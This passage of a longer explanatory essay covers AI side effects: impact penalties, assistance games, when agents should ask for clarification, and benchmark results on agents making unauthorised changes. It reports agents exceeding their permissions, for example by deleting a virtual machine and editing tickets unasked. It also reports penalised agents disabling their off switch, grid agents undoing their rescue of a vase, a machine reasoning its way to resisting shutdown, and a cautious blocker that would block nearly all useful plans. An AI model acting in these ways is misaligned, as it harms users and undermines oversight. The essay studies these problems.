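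### From tidying folders to climate policy

None of these results suggests that a current model would respond to a climate goal by killing people. A model that deletes a backup may not have found out from the folder that an old-looking file is the only copy of something important. It already has the information that people want to stay alive, because that is in almost everything it has read. Agents could therefore overstep in a fifth of awkward software tasks and still avoid the extreme plans in Russell's story.

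The software results are more relevant to the ordinary work of a climate project, in which agents might manage data from power stations, negotiate with suppliers or adjust the settings of an electricity grid. If an agent oversteps in 1% of tasks and the tasks are independent, the chance that it oversteps at least once in 500 tasks is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. Most such mistakes would be minor, and a government would probably check a change to the grid more carefully than a programmer checks a folder. But if a mistake caused a blackout, nobody could undo the damage by restoring a backup.

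A government can't use these percentages to estimate how likely a climate plan is to go wrong. The software tests involve short tasks with clear records, while a climate plan's effects may take decades to appear. *Overeager Coding Agents* also acknowledges that its method works only when researchers can list the boundaries before the agent starts. They would have to decide whether anyone should reflect sunlight before they could use this method to score an agent's decision about it.

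## Limiting side effects without listing them

A designer who wants to prevent side effects seems to need a list of them, just as the researchers who tested coding agents needed a list of boundaries. From about 2016, several researchers tried to avoid needing one by penalising change in general. A robot that loses points for changing things has a reason not to break a vase, even if its designer never thought about vases.

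Their proposals mostly share one form:

total reward = task reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state)

The part after the minus sign is the impact penalty. The baseline state is what the designer compares the world with, such as the state the world would be in if the system had done nothing. The deviation d measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and the weight λ is the number of points subtracted for each unit of deviation.

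Penalizing side effects is more flexible than banning them. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to make an omelette. A ban on irreversible changes would stop it from breaking eggs. Under a penalty, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but saving a second or two by walking through a vase doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

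### Pushing a box out of the way

Researchers tried the three best-known methods on the same small puzzle. An agent moves one square at a time across a grid towards a goal, and a box blocks its path. If the agent takes the shortest route, it pushes the box down into a corner and can never get it out. If it takes a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the right. The designer would prefer the longer route, but the task reward depends only on reaching the goal quickly.

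Penalizing the agent for making it impossible to return to the starting position fails here. If the agent pushes the box to the right, it can push the box back, but it will then be standing on the wrong side of it. Neither route allows an exact return, so both get the full penalty and the agent takes the shorter one.

*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed instead, measures how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

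d = average over all states x of max(R(baseline, x) − R(actual, x), 0)

In the simplest version, R(s, x) is 1 if the agent can get from state s to state x, and 0 if it can't. The "max" means that losing access to a state counts, but gaining access to one doesn't.

Suppose there are ten possible arrangements of agent and box, and the agent could reach all ten if it did nothing. It can still reach eight after pushing the box to the right, but only four after pushing it into the corner. The deviations are 0.2 and 0.6. Suppose also that the goal is worth 50 points, each step costs one, and the routes take five and seven steps. If the agent pays the penalty once, its total rewards are:

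| Weight λ | Box into the corner | Box to the right | Stay put |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 43 | 0 |
| 10 | 39 | 41 | 0 |
| 300 | −135 | −17 | 0 |

The agent pushes the box to the right at any weight between 5 and 215. It traps the box at lower weights and does nothing at higher ones.

*Attainable utility preservation* replaces the count of states with a set of auxiliary goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the deviation, apart from a scaling factor, as

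d = average over auxiliary goals i of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

where Qᵢ is the best score the agent could still get on goal i. Nobody wants the agent to pursue these goals. They only measure how much an action changes what it could do. Suppose the agent could score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on three such goals if it did nothing, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7 after pushing the box to the right, and 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3 after trapping it. The deviations are then about 0.03 and 0.33.

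Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, so they contained no information about what the designer wanted. Five of these goals were enough to protect the box, because different goals often depend on the same things. Damage to a factory machine interferes with every goal that depends on the machine, probably including the one the designer forgot to mention.

The *future-task reward* pays a bonus instead of charging a penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, imagine that the agent will get a second, unknown task in the same place. In a predictable world, the bonus at the end of the current task is

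λ × average over future tasks i of min(γ^Nᵢ, γ^Mᵢ)

where Nᵢ is the number of steps that task i would take from the actual state and Mᵢ is the number from the baseline state. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so a slow task counts for less. With γ = 0.99, a task ten steps away counts for 0.90, and an impossible one counts for nothing.

If each of the ten arrangements is a possible future task and distance doesn't matter, pushing the box to the right earns 0.8λ and trapping it earns 0.4λ. The 0.4λ difference is the same as under relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues show that the two methods always give the same incentives in a predictable world.

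### Results on the grids

All three methods kept the box out of the corner. Another puzzle showed why the future-task reward needs a baseline. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, and the agent has a goal elsewhere. Once the person eats the sushi, no future task can involve it, so an agent that earns a bonus for keeping tasks possible takes the dish away. A baseline in which the agent does nothing removes this incentive, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway.

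Krakovna and colleagues also used a harder puzzle, in which an agent collects three coins from among three boxes. Their exact calculation ran out of memory on it, so they used a small neural network to estimate the bonus. The average number of unwanted events per attempt was:

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Box trapped | Side effects in the three-coin puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 3 |
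| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| For future tasks, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.04 |
| For future tasks, do-nothing baseline | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.04 |

The method clearly helped, but a puzzle with three boxes was already too big to solve exactly, and the estimate used instead failed to prevent about a third of the side effects.

The 2018 results also depended on information that a real designer wouldn't have. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of safe performance, which included whether the agent had trapped the box. Tuning the penalty this way required knowing the side effect in advance, which the method was meant to make unnecessary. The 2020 experiments were fairer because they used the largest weight that still let the agent finish its task.

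### Larger worlds and language models

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a more realistic test world, in which patterns grow and change by themselves. The paper said that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both needed more research before they could work in large, changing worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then applied attainable utility preservation to four *SafeLife* tasks. With only one random auxiliary goal, the agent completed the tasks and avoided many side effects.

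This research has continued on a small scale. For example, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) reuses one of its baselines. But most attention has moved to language models, and *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied these models' side effects during evaluation, not training. Developers also rely on written rules, such as those on side effects in OpenAI's Model Spec.

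Side effects are still a problem. In tests for *TheMCPCompany* (2025), an agent running GPT-5 permanently deleted a virtual machine by mistake. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases where a coding agent completes a harmless task but causes damage along the way.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often this happens in office work. Eleven models each attempted 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of runs. For instance, an agent asked to reply to a customer's email about an outage might also comment on an internal ticket about it. The rate was 38.8% for ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked before changing anything, and 8.4% for the rest. Telling three of the models to confirm changes first cut violations by 52 to 71%, but also lowered their task completion rates by 13 to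 17 percentage points.

Even for email and calendars, people need a list to measure side effects. To score these runs, the researchers had to specify the permitted changes for every task. Three outside reviewers mostly agreed with their choices, but couldn't reach a majority on some changes.

Two recent experiments apply penalties to language-model agents. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents do each other favours that can harm an absent team. A penalty for such harm reduced it from 43.9% to 24.1% of risky favours, but the share of favours that agents agreed to do also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. This penalty targets a harm the researchers had already identified rather than change in general. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) comes closer to the original idea by adapting attainable utility preservation to language models. The penalty's weight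 rises automatically after a mistake and falls after safe actions.

### What the world would have been like otherwise

An impact penalty depends on the baseline it compares the world with, and each of the usual choices causes problems. Using the starting state as the baseline penalises the agent for changes it didn't cause. In the sushi puzzle, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility with this baseline took the dish off the belt to keep the world as it was.

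Comparing the current world with one in which the agent never acted removes that problem but creates another, called offsetting. In one puzzle, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the penalty counts an intact vase as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break.

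Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing *at that step*. The agent is penalized once for moving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. But this baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing. One remedy is to simulate what would follow from the action and from inaction, and compare the results.

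Krakovna and colleagues show that that remedy is also incomplete. In their example, an agent going to the shops opens the front door, and the wind will knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent incurs the simulated penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it later closes it. After that, the vase would break if the agent did nothing, so letting it break adds no further penalty, and the agent has no reason to go back and close the door.

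Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted, and rewarding the agent for as long as the task remains done, so that it won't undo its work. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans object in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) that many tasks have no clear moment of completion. A system that keeps receiving reward after finishing also has a reason to avoid being switched off.

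Inaction may not be safe. A driverless car that does nothing on a motorway will crash. If that crash is the baseline for measuring side effects, spilling coffee on the seats makes nothing worse, so the car receives no penalty for it.

The penalty's weight is hard to set because the system may cause damage if it is too low and do nothing useful if it is too high. In the original tests of attainable utility preservation, reaching the goal earned the agent one point but ended its ability to pursue any auxiliary goal, which brought a penalty of λ points, where λ is the weight. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the system does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be so narrow that a single reduction takes the system from doing nothing to doing harm. This is especially likely where small actions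 have large, unpredictable consequences, as they do for the weather.

### Learning the real goal later

These methods began as reasonable guesses about what a careful agent would do. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) tried to define the problem these methods solve. In their model, a type of assistance game, the designer has a true objective, which she reveals to the agent in full at some later time. Until then, the agent has only a range of possible objectives and their probabilities.

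If she has the same chance p of revealing the objective at every step, the agent should value each state by

(1 − p) × average reward now + p × average reward it could achieve from there

Both averages cover all the objectives she might have. Suppose trapping the box gives an average reward of 12 now but leaves only 50 achievable later, because some objectives involve moving the box. Pushing it to the right gives 10 now and leaves 100. At p = 1%, the state with the trapped box is worth more, by 12.4 to 10.9. At p = 10%, the state with the box on the right is worth more, by 19 to 15.8. So in this model, caution is justified when correction is likely. If nobody is ever going to correct the agent, the best it can do is maximise the average reward.

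Turner and colleagues compared an agent that had an attainable-utility penalty with an ordinary one by revealing a new objective after ten steps. Over 1,000 random objectives, the penalized agent did better on 78% in the box puzzle, but on only 49% in a puzzle where it could bump into a person. The researchers don't know why the results differ. The penalized agent also did nearly as well as the ordinary one when the real objective was the exact opposite of avoiding the side effect and reaching the goal, which suggests it had remained able to pursue either objective.

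The model shows what impact penalties are for, but it doesn't show that any existing penalty is the best solution. Turner and colleagues say choosing the baseline remains "more of an art than a science". They also say that knowing which motives a system should have is different from knowing how to train them into it, and they warn that an agent that keeps its own options open might stop people from correcting it.

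The model also rests on an optimistic assumption, that the designer knows her true objective from the start and only reveals it late. An engineer in 1930 could not have revealed that she cared about the effect of refrigerator gases on the ozone layer, before anyone knew they damaged it. If the agent's description of the world leaves out ozone, none of the objectives it considers can include ozone either.

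### When success is the largest change of all

Impact penalties discourage a system from changing what would have happened anyway. That makes sense when the aim is to keep a robot from breaking a vase. But if nobody acts on climate change, the world keeps warming, so a baseline of doing nothing includes the harm that the system is supposed to prevent. Stopping the warming would therefore bring an enormous penalty. Lindner and colleagues point out that if a system found a free way to capture carbon dioxide alongside its other work, an impact penalty would discourage the system from using it.

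The faults from the conveyor belts return on a much larger scale.

| Baseline | Is continued warming penalised? | What else goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The world today | Yes | The system also pays for new towns, new industries and other changes that people want |
| The world if the system had never acted | No | Once it has its reward for removing carbon, the system gains by releasing it again |
| The world if the system had skipped its latest step | No | The system has little reason to repair slow damage that it has already set in motion |

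A baseline in which warming continues can also hide damage. If a coral reef would die by 2060 without any action, a plan that kills it in 2060 by some other means is not penalized for it. Marklund and colleagues note that the baseline in this research is a reference point for measuring impact, not for judging how well things turn out. With climate change, those two reference points are very different.

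Lowering the weight until a large project becomes worthwhile doesn't solve the problem. Suppose stopping the warming earns 100 points and the designer could somehow add up all the changes each plan makes.

| Plan | Intended change | Unwanted change | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the energy system | 80 | 5 | 57.5 | 15 |
| Reflect sunlight | 20 | 30 | 75 | 50 |
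| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reflecting sunlight scores higher than rebuilding the energy system at every weight above zero, because it changes less in total. Rebuilding can score higher only if the designer exempts the intended changes, which means she has to specify them. Closing coal power stations is presumably intended. It is less clear whether the lost mining jobs are part of the plan or a side effect, or how the system should treat higher steel prices.

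Counting only losses, as relative reachability does, helps a little because the system is then not penalized for making a cooler future possible. But in a test with an off switch, Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with a do-nothing baseline disabled the switch if the penalty counted only losses, and left it alone if the penalty also counted gains. A penalty that leaves a system freer to improve the climate could therefore also leave it freer to prevent its own shutdown.

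The delayed-specification model is more promising in one respect because it values options directly. Warming destroys options, so an agent that doesn't yet know what people want has a reason to slow it. But valuing options would also give the agent a reason to take the sushi. On a planetary scale, that could mean preventing people from using up anything they might want later.

A penalty could work better if it measured things people care about. Attainable utility preservation allows this because a designer can replace its random auxiliary goals with ones such as growing food or sustaining wildlife. Lindner and colleagues object that choosing and weighting those goals brings back the original specification problem. They are right, but a few general goals can replace a long list, as a general rule against harm can. The goal of growing food, for example, covers soil, rainfall and pollinating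 insects, because growing food depends on all of them. So a penalty probably can't permit the intended change and block the rest without some account of what people value, but that account doesn't have to name every unwanted effect.

### Low impact in a factory

A robot that brings headlights to an assembly line is a much better candidate for an impact penalty. Its job changes very little, since it only moves a headlight from a shelf to a car. If the robot stops, the line may have to wait, but nobody gets hurt. People have arranged the factory to suit their work, so nearly any other lasting change is likely to be bad. Spilled paint, a broken machine or an injured worker would make many later tasks harder, and a penalty can discourage such changes without anyone listing them.

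Even in a factory, this approach works only for some jobs. Lindner and colleagues imagine a system that runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty for each kilogram of waste. One reaction might release ten tonnes of harmless oxygen and another a single tonne of poison. The penalty is lower for the poison, and changing the penalty per kilogram doesn't help unless it makes the system shut down the plant. Somebody has to tell the system which waste is toxic.

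A low impact for each job also doesn't guarantee a low impact overall. If a carmaker had 10,000 agents each make one small purchase of a metal, each purchase might look negligible, but the agents together could buy all of the metal on the market.

Lindner and colleagues also suggest having a system ask its designer for feedback when a plan's measured impact is high, instead of scoring the plan lower. The headlight robot would rarely need to ask, while a system working on the climate would have to ask about almost every important decision. The climate system could at least propose large changes without being penalized.

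## Uncertainty about the goal, and when to ask

Lindner and colleagues would have an AI system ask questions as a safeguard, in addition to giving it an impact penalty. Stuart Russell gives questions a much larger role. In his alternative to the standard model of AI, a machine is never sure what its goal is.

Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sets out three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what these are, and it learns about them from what people do. Giving an instruction is something people do, so the machine should treat "solve climate change" as evidence about what the speaker wants, not as a formula to maximise.

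The careers organisation 80,000 Hours gives an example of this in its podcast introduction to Russell's ideas. Someone who asks for a cup of coffee probably believes she can get one nearby at a reasonable price. If the nearest café is hundreds of miles away, the machine should check with her before setting out. Russell says in the interview that software already does this in a trivial way when an airline's website asks whether a passenger prefers an aisle or a window seat.

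### Assistance games and inverse reward design

Russell makes the proposal precise with the assistance game, a mathematical model with two players, a person and a machine. Both receive the same reward

R(s, a_H, a_R, θ)

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the person and the machine, and θ stands for her preferences. She knows θ, but the machine has only a range of possibilities and their probabilities, which it updates as it watches her. Because she knows that the machine is learning, she can also choose her actions to teach it.

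Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a babysitting robot with the fixed goal of taking the children to the park every Saturday. One Saturday the park is on fire, and the mother blocks the door and screams at the robot to stop. The robot tries to get past her, whereas a robot in an assistance game would conclude that she probably doesn't want the children to go.

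*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to a reward function. The machine assumes that the designer chose her formula because it led to good behaviour in the situations she had in mind:

P(true reward | formula) ∝ P(formula | true reward, situations she had in mind) × P(true reward)

Suppose a designer writes a formula for a robot that crosses grass and dirt to reach a target, and none of her maps contains lava. An ordinary robot that later comes to lava will use whatever score the formula gives it. Under inverse reward design, the robot treats the formula as no evidence about whether lava is safe, because the formula would have worked equally well on her maps whether lava was harmless or disastrous. A cautious robot therefore goes around the lava.

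### What an answer is worth

An agent that is unsure what people want can ask them, but Pu and colleagues mention that questions interrupt people, make the agent wait, and reduce trust if it asks too often. They suggest that an agent should ask when it expects the value of the answer to outweigh these drawbacks.

Suppose an agent moving customer records finds an old archive. Deleting it saves the company $100 if nobody needs it, but costs $10,000 if somebody does. The agent thinks there is a 5% chance that somebody needs it. The manager knows the answer, and asking her takes $10 worth of her time.

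- Delete: 0.95 × $100 − 0.05 × $10,000 = −$405
- Keep: $0
- Ask, then do what she says: 0.95 × $100 + 0.05 × $0 − $10 = $85

The agent should ask. Now suppose the company has a backup, so that a wrong deletion costs only $50 to undo.

| Choice | A mistake costs $10,000 | A mistake costs $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | −$405 | $92.50 |
| Keep | $0 | $0 |
| Ask first | $85 | $85 |

With a backup, the agent does better by deleting the archive without asking, even though it is exactly as unsure as before. The value of an answer, before subtracting the cost of the question, is

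(average value of the best choice once the agent knows the answer) − (value of the best choice without it)

which is $95 in the first case and $2.50 in the second.

Similar reasoning gives a machine a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose its plan is worth U to a person, and the machine doesn't know whether U is positive or negative. Going ahead yields the average of U, and switching itself off yields zero. If the machine lets her decide, and she stops the plan exactly when U is negative, it gets the average of max(U, 0), which is never lower than either. Russell therefore says that an uncertain machine has a "nonnegative incentive" to let people switch it off. The result depends on her being a good judge of the plan.

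### When the machine has learned enough

The incentive to ask shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. If it put the chance that somebody needs the archive at one in 2,000 instead of one in 20, an answer would be worth only $5 even without a backup. Asking costs $10, so the agent would delete the archive without asking. This is sensible if its estimate is right, but if the estimate is wrong, nobody gets the chance to correct it.

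Researchers at MIRI think this undermines Russell's proposal, and call it the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten explains it with a machine that considers only three possibilities: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When people try to switch it off, the machine expects a better result from resisting, finding out which of the three they want, and then filling the universe with it.

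Russell replied that this machine is badly designed because it gives zero probability to everything except office supplies. Bayesian updating multiplies each starting probability by the strength of the evidence, so a probability that starts at zero stays at zero however much people protest. He would start the machine with a much wider range of possible preferences. If that range left out people's exact preferences but included some that were only 0.1% off, he thought people would probably still be far better off than without the machine.

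Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that a machine would stop deferring once it expected no further evidence to be worth gathering, even if it was still uncertain. It could predict when this would happen and protect itself beforehand. He also thinks that any rule for learning preferences that people can currently write down would end up far from what they value.

The blog post concludes that the dispute depends on whether a machine could form a mistaken view of human preferences that nobody can correct. Broad goals make this more likely, because the range of possible preferences the machine starts with may leave out more of what matters. Including general possibilities, such as different views on how much people mind damage to their health, would make the range less likely to be incomplete, just as a general rule against harm can replace a long list of specific ones.

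### What silence means

To learn from a person's choice, a machine also has to know what she was choosing between. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) imagine a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper pack beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging.

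The robot in their model assumes that people usually, but not always, choose what they like best. It represents this with much the same formula that developers use to learn a reward from pairs of answers. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that she values the flashy pack at 2 points and the cheap one at 0, or the reverse. If she saw both packs, she would buy the flashy one 88% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second, so her buying it should raise the robot's belief that she likes flashy packaging from 50% to 88%. If she saw only the flashy pack, she would have bought it in either case, so the belief should stay at 50%.

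Freedman and colleagues also simulated a person teaching a robot to cross a grid containing lava. She considered only routes that ended at a square called the goal, although one route that never reached it would have avoided the lava. The robot assumed she had considered that route and rejected it. It therefore misjudged her preferences, and its behaviour scored 0.666 points lower than it would have with the right assumption, on a grid where the goal was worth 2 points. When the researchers chose the person's options at random, the robot's typical mistake about them did no harm. The worst results came from mistakes in which the robot thought the person had rejected the best option when it had not been open to her.

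Machines would have to guess whether people rejected an option or never thought of it. In its summary of Russell's views, 80,000 Hours lists this among the problems engineers still have to solve. Inverse reward design handles the lava example well only because the robot knows which maps the designer used. If the robot wrongly believed the designer had considered lava, it would take her silence as permission to cross it.

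The same difficulty arises when a ministry's climate goal doesn't mention reflecting sunlight. The minister may have ruled it out, may have assumed that nobody would try it, or may never have heard of it. An agent can ask her which, but a broad goal leaves out too many things for the agent to ask about them all.

### How often an agent has to ask

If an agent keeps acting without asking for help, even very small risks eventually add up. Plaut, Zhu and Russell studied this problem in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025). Their agent meets one situation after another, and in each it can act or ask a mentor what she would do. Its score is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step.

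The paper first proves that, in general, the agent must keep asking forever at a constant rate, such as once every 50 steps, or it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. This is true even if the agent can apply what it learns in one situation to very similar ones, because the mentor's behaviour may be so complicated that her past answers never determine what she would do next.

Their second result is more hopeful. The rate of asking can fall towards zero, while the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, if two conditions hold:

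- The mentor's behaviour follows a rule from a family that a machine could learn from examples if mistakes were harmless. Formally, the family needs a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the situations arrive with enough randomness. Both numbers measure how many different patterns the rules could fit.
- The agent can transfer knowledge, because an action that the mentor takes in one situation is almost as safe in a very similar one.

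For example, if the number of questions grew with the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask 100 questions in its first 10,000 steps (1% of steps) and 1,000 in its first million (0.1%).

A robot that carries headlights to an assembly line probably meets both conditions, because it sees much the same shelves and cars every day. Large climate decisions are few and very different. An agent that had learned when a government would approve a wind farm would still have little basis for predicting whether that government would approve a plan to reflect sunlight, so it should expect to keep asking.

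### Do current agents ask well?

Developers don't generally build language models as explicit players in assistance games, but the models can ask questions, and several groups have tested how well they do it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) paired detailed reports of software faults with vague summaries. Agents got the full report, only the summary, or the summary and the chance to question a simulated user who had read the full report. Talking to the user improved results by up to 74% over working from the summary alone. But the models had trouble telling complete reports from incomplete ones, so they often misjudged when to ask.

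Pu and colleagues used longer tasks. In February 2026 they released 285 incomplete versions of tasks from office work, software repair and online tool use. Most versions lacked one or two pieces of information. The table gives the share of the 100 online-tool tasks that a model completed in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Full instructions | Information missing | Missing, but able to ask | Attempts in which it asked |
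|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Asking recovered over half the loss for the first two models, but none of the three got back to its original score. In software repair, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% and gained nothing, although it had started higher, at 79%. But GPT-5.2 gained less per question than most of the other models, and an AI judge found that it asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the attempts in which it asked any.

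The models did ask less when questions would be more of an interruption. Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when told that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to help, but 124 when told that the user was a busy executive. Its gain from asking fell from 25.6 to 16.7 points, so it kept about two thirds of the benefit with about half as many questions.

These models are about a year old, and newer ones may ask more sensibly. But a test that only rewards finished tasks would encourage them to ask about everything, so *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) penalises agents both for asking too much and for failing to ask when they should.

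It also matters when the agent gets its answer. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, give the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a table of quarterly results before it learns that the user meant the company's financial quarters. In May 2026 they tested this with 84 of the incomplete tasks from Pu and colleagues and more than 6,000 runs. They didn't let the agents ask. Instead, they supplied the missing information after the agent had used up a set share of the actions that the task normally takes. These are the success rates over three attempts on the online-tool tasks:

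| When the information arrived | Goal was unclear | Data source was unclear |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that misunderstands the goal wastes nearly all its later work, whereas an agent that lacks a data source can still do some useful work and may find the source itself. Some of these percentages are based on only a handful of tasks. Gulati and colleagues also say that information of any type does more harm than good after the halfway point, but their results for software repair contradict this. Agents that learned about a missing constraint 90% of the way through those tasks succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for agents that never learned about it.

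In 300 further sessions, three models decided for themselves when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, typically around the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When the goal was unclear, the models that asked usually did so too late to gain much.

### Blocking whatever might be forbidden

An agent that can't get an answer in time could instead assume the worst about what people meant. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking agents with a separate AI system that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. This system would estimate how likely each proposed action is to cause harm, and block the action if the probability is too high.

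A safety requirement written in ordinary words can have several readings, and the system may not know which one people intended. The cautious rule is to block an action if *any* plausible reading is too likely to be violated:

block if P(the action violates reading i) > t for any plausible reading i

where t is the highest acceptable risk. Suppose a company tells its agent not to disturb customers while it moves their records. The system thinks there is a 60% chance that this means keeping the website online, a 25% chance that it means leaving customers' data unchanged, and a 15% chance that it means sending them no messages. The agent wants to email customers a warning, which certainly violates the third reading but neither of the others. The average risk is 15%, so a system that used the average and accepted risks of up to 20% would allow the email. The cautious rule blocks it.

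This causes the company little trouble, because the agent can ask about the email or leave it out. It causes much more trouble with a broad goal, which affects more people and gives a requirement such as "do no harm" more plausible readings. If 30 readings each ruled out a tenth of the possible plans, independently of one another, only about 4% of plans would remain (0.9³⁰), and these would tend to be the ones that change least. Closing a coal power station counts as harming its workers under one reading, and keeping it open counts as harming the people who breathe its smoke under another.

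If the system checked only actions, doing nothing would always pass, even though the climate would keep warming. If it checked inaction too, it might block every option. Bengio and colleagues defend caution with the precautionary principle, which scientists have also applied to geoengineering. The principle seems right for reflecting sunlight, where a mistake could affect the whole world, but it would be a poor reason to block a wind farm that somebody might object to.

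The system could ignore more of the unlikely interpretations of the goal, but one of those might be what people meant. It also can't account for an interpretation it has never considered.

### Asking someone who doesn't know

In the calculation about the archive, as in the benchmarks on clarifying questions, somebody knew the answer. Suppose the 5% risk is instead that tax law requires the company to keep the records, and that the manager has never heard of such a law. She will tell the agent to delete the archive whether or not the law exists. If the agent trusts her, the average result is −$405 − $10 = −$415. The agent would have done better to keep the archive without asking.

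The agent could avoid this by allowing for what she doesn't know. If it knows that she would say "delete" in either case, it learns nothing from her answer and should keep the archive or ask an accountant.

Agents don't always look for missing facts when they could, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *EpiSEM-Bench*. They built 300 pairs of tasks in which an action such as a payment was allowed in one version and forbidden in the other. They hid the facts needed to tell the versions apart, such as the spending limit, but gave the agent an audit tool that could reveal them. All ten models took fewer forbidden actions when they had the tool. But some didn't use it consistently, and models that got the facts didn't always act correctly.

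No audit tool can supply a preference that a person hasn't formed. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) suggests that people probably can't fully express their preferences about broad matters, and may not have conscious access to them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safe agents must be able to handle incomplete preferences, in which a person neither ranks one option above another nor considers them equally good. Russell notes that researchers have extended assistance games to people who don't know their own preferences. Such a person can learn what she likes by trying things, and the machine can learn along with her. This would work well for choosing coffee but not for choosing a climate goal, because a government can't try out several climates first.

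A climate agent would also have to decide whom to ask. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that people with different interests may have a reason to mislead a machine that serves them all. Suppose reflecting sunlight would benefit one country by 3 points and harm another by 2, and the machine maximises the total. The second country could stop the plan by claiming it would lose 10.

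Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent will do about as well as its mentor, so their result doesn't help with the mentor's ignorance either. Most engineers in 1930 would have approved of CFCs, and an agent that learned perfectly from them would have too. When a principal doesn't know the answer, asking her helps mainly if the agent tells her something new. For example, if a minister learns from the agent's question that reflecting sunlight might shift a neighbouring country's rainfall, she can talk to that country before she decides.

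## Agreed limits and delegation in stages

A minister who wants to consult her neighbours can meanwhile give an AI agent one limited piece of the climate goal rather than the whole goal, study the result, and choose the next piece once she knows more. At each stage, she has to describe only the work immediately ahead.

### Painting every car pink

Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on an early version of this approach, called task-directed AI. A task-directed system does limited jobs that its users choose, instead of making its own long-term plans for the world. The Arbital article *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* proposes, as a safety test, that people should be able to ask such a system to paint all the cars on Earth pink.

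The order is silly, but it is clear and the job has an obvious end. The designers would still have to get a lot right:

- The system has to identify the goal. If someone shows its camera a picture of a pink car and says "do this", it might try to fill the camera's view with pink, or to make people show it more pictures.
- It has to paint the cars and then stop. It shouldn't paint everything that could conceivably count as a car, or build a second AI system that carries on painting.
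- It must not run people over on the way to a car, or use poisonous paint because it is cheaper.
- An abort button has to stop any machines that the system has built, as well as the system itself.
- The system shouldn't gather more resources or abilities than the job needs, and it should ask before acquiring new ones.

Giving an AI system a limited task saves people from having to describe a good future, but they still have to limit side effects and decide when the system should stop. Arbital gives several reasons to expect limited tasks to be safer. Users can answer questions before and during the work, and the system doesn't need to be as powerful as possible. It may also be easier to find one safe way of doing a job than to specify everything people value.

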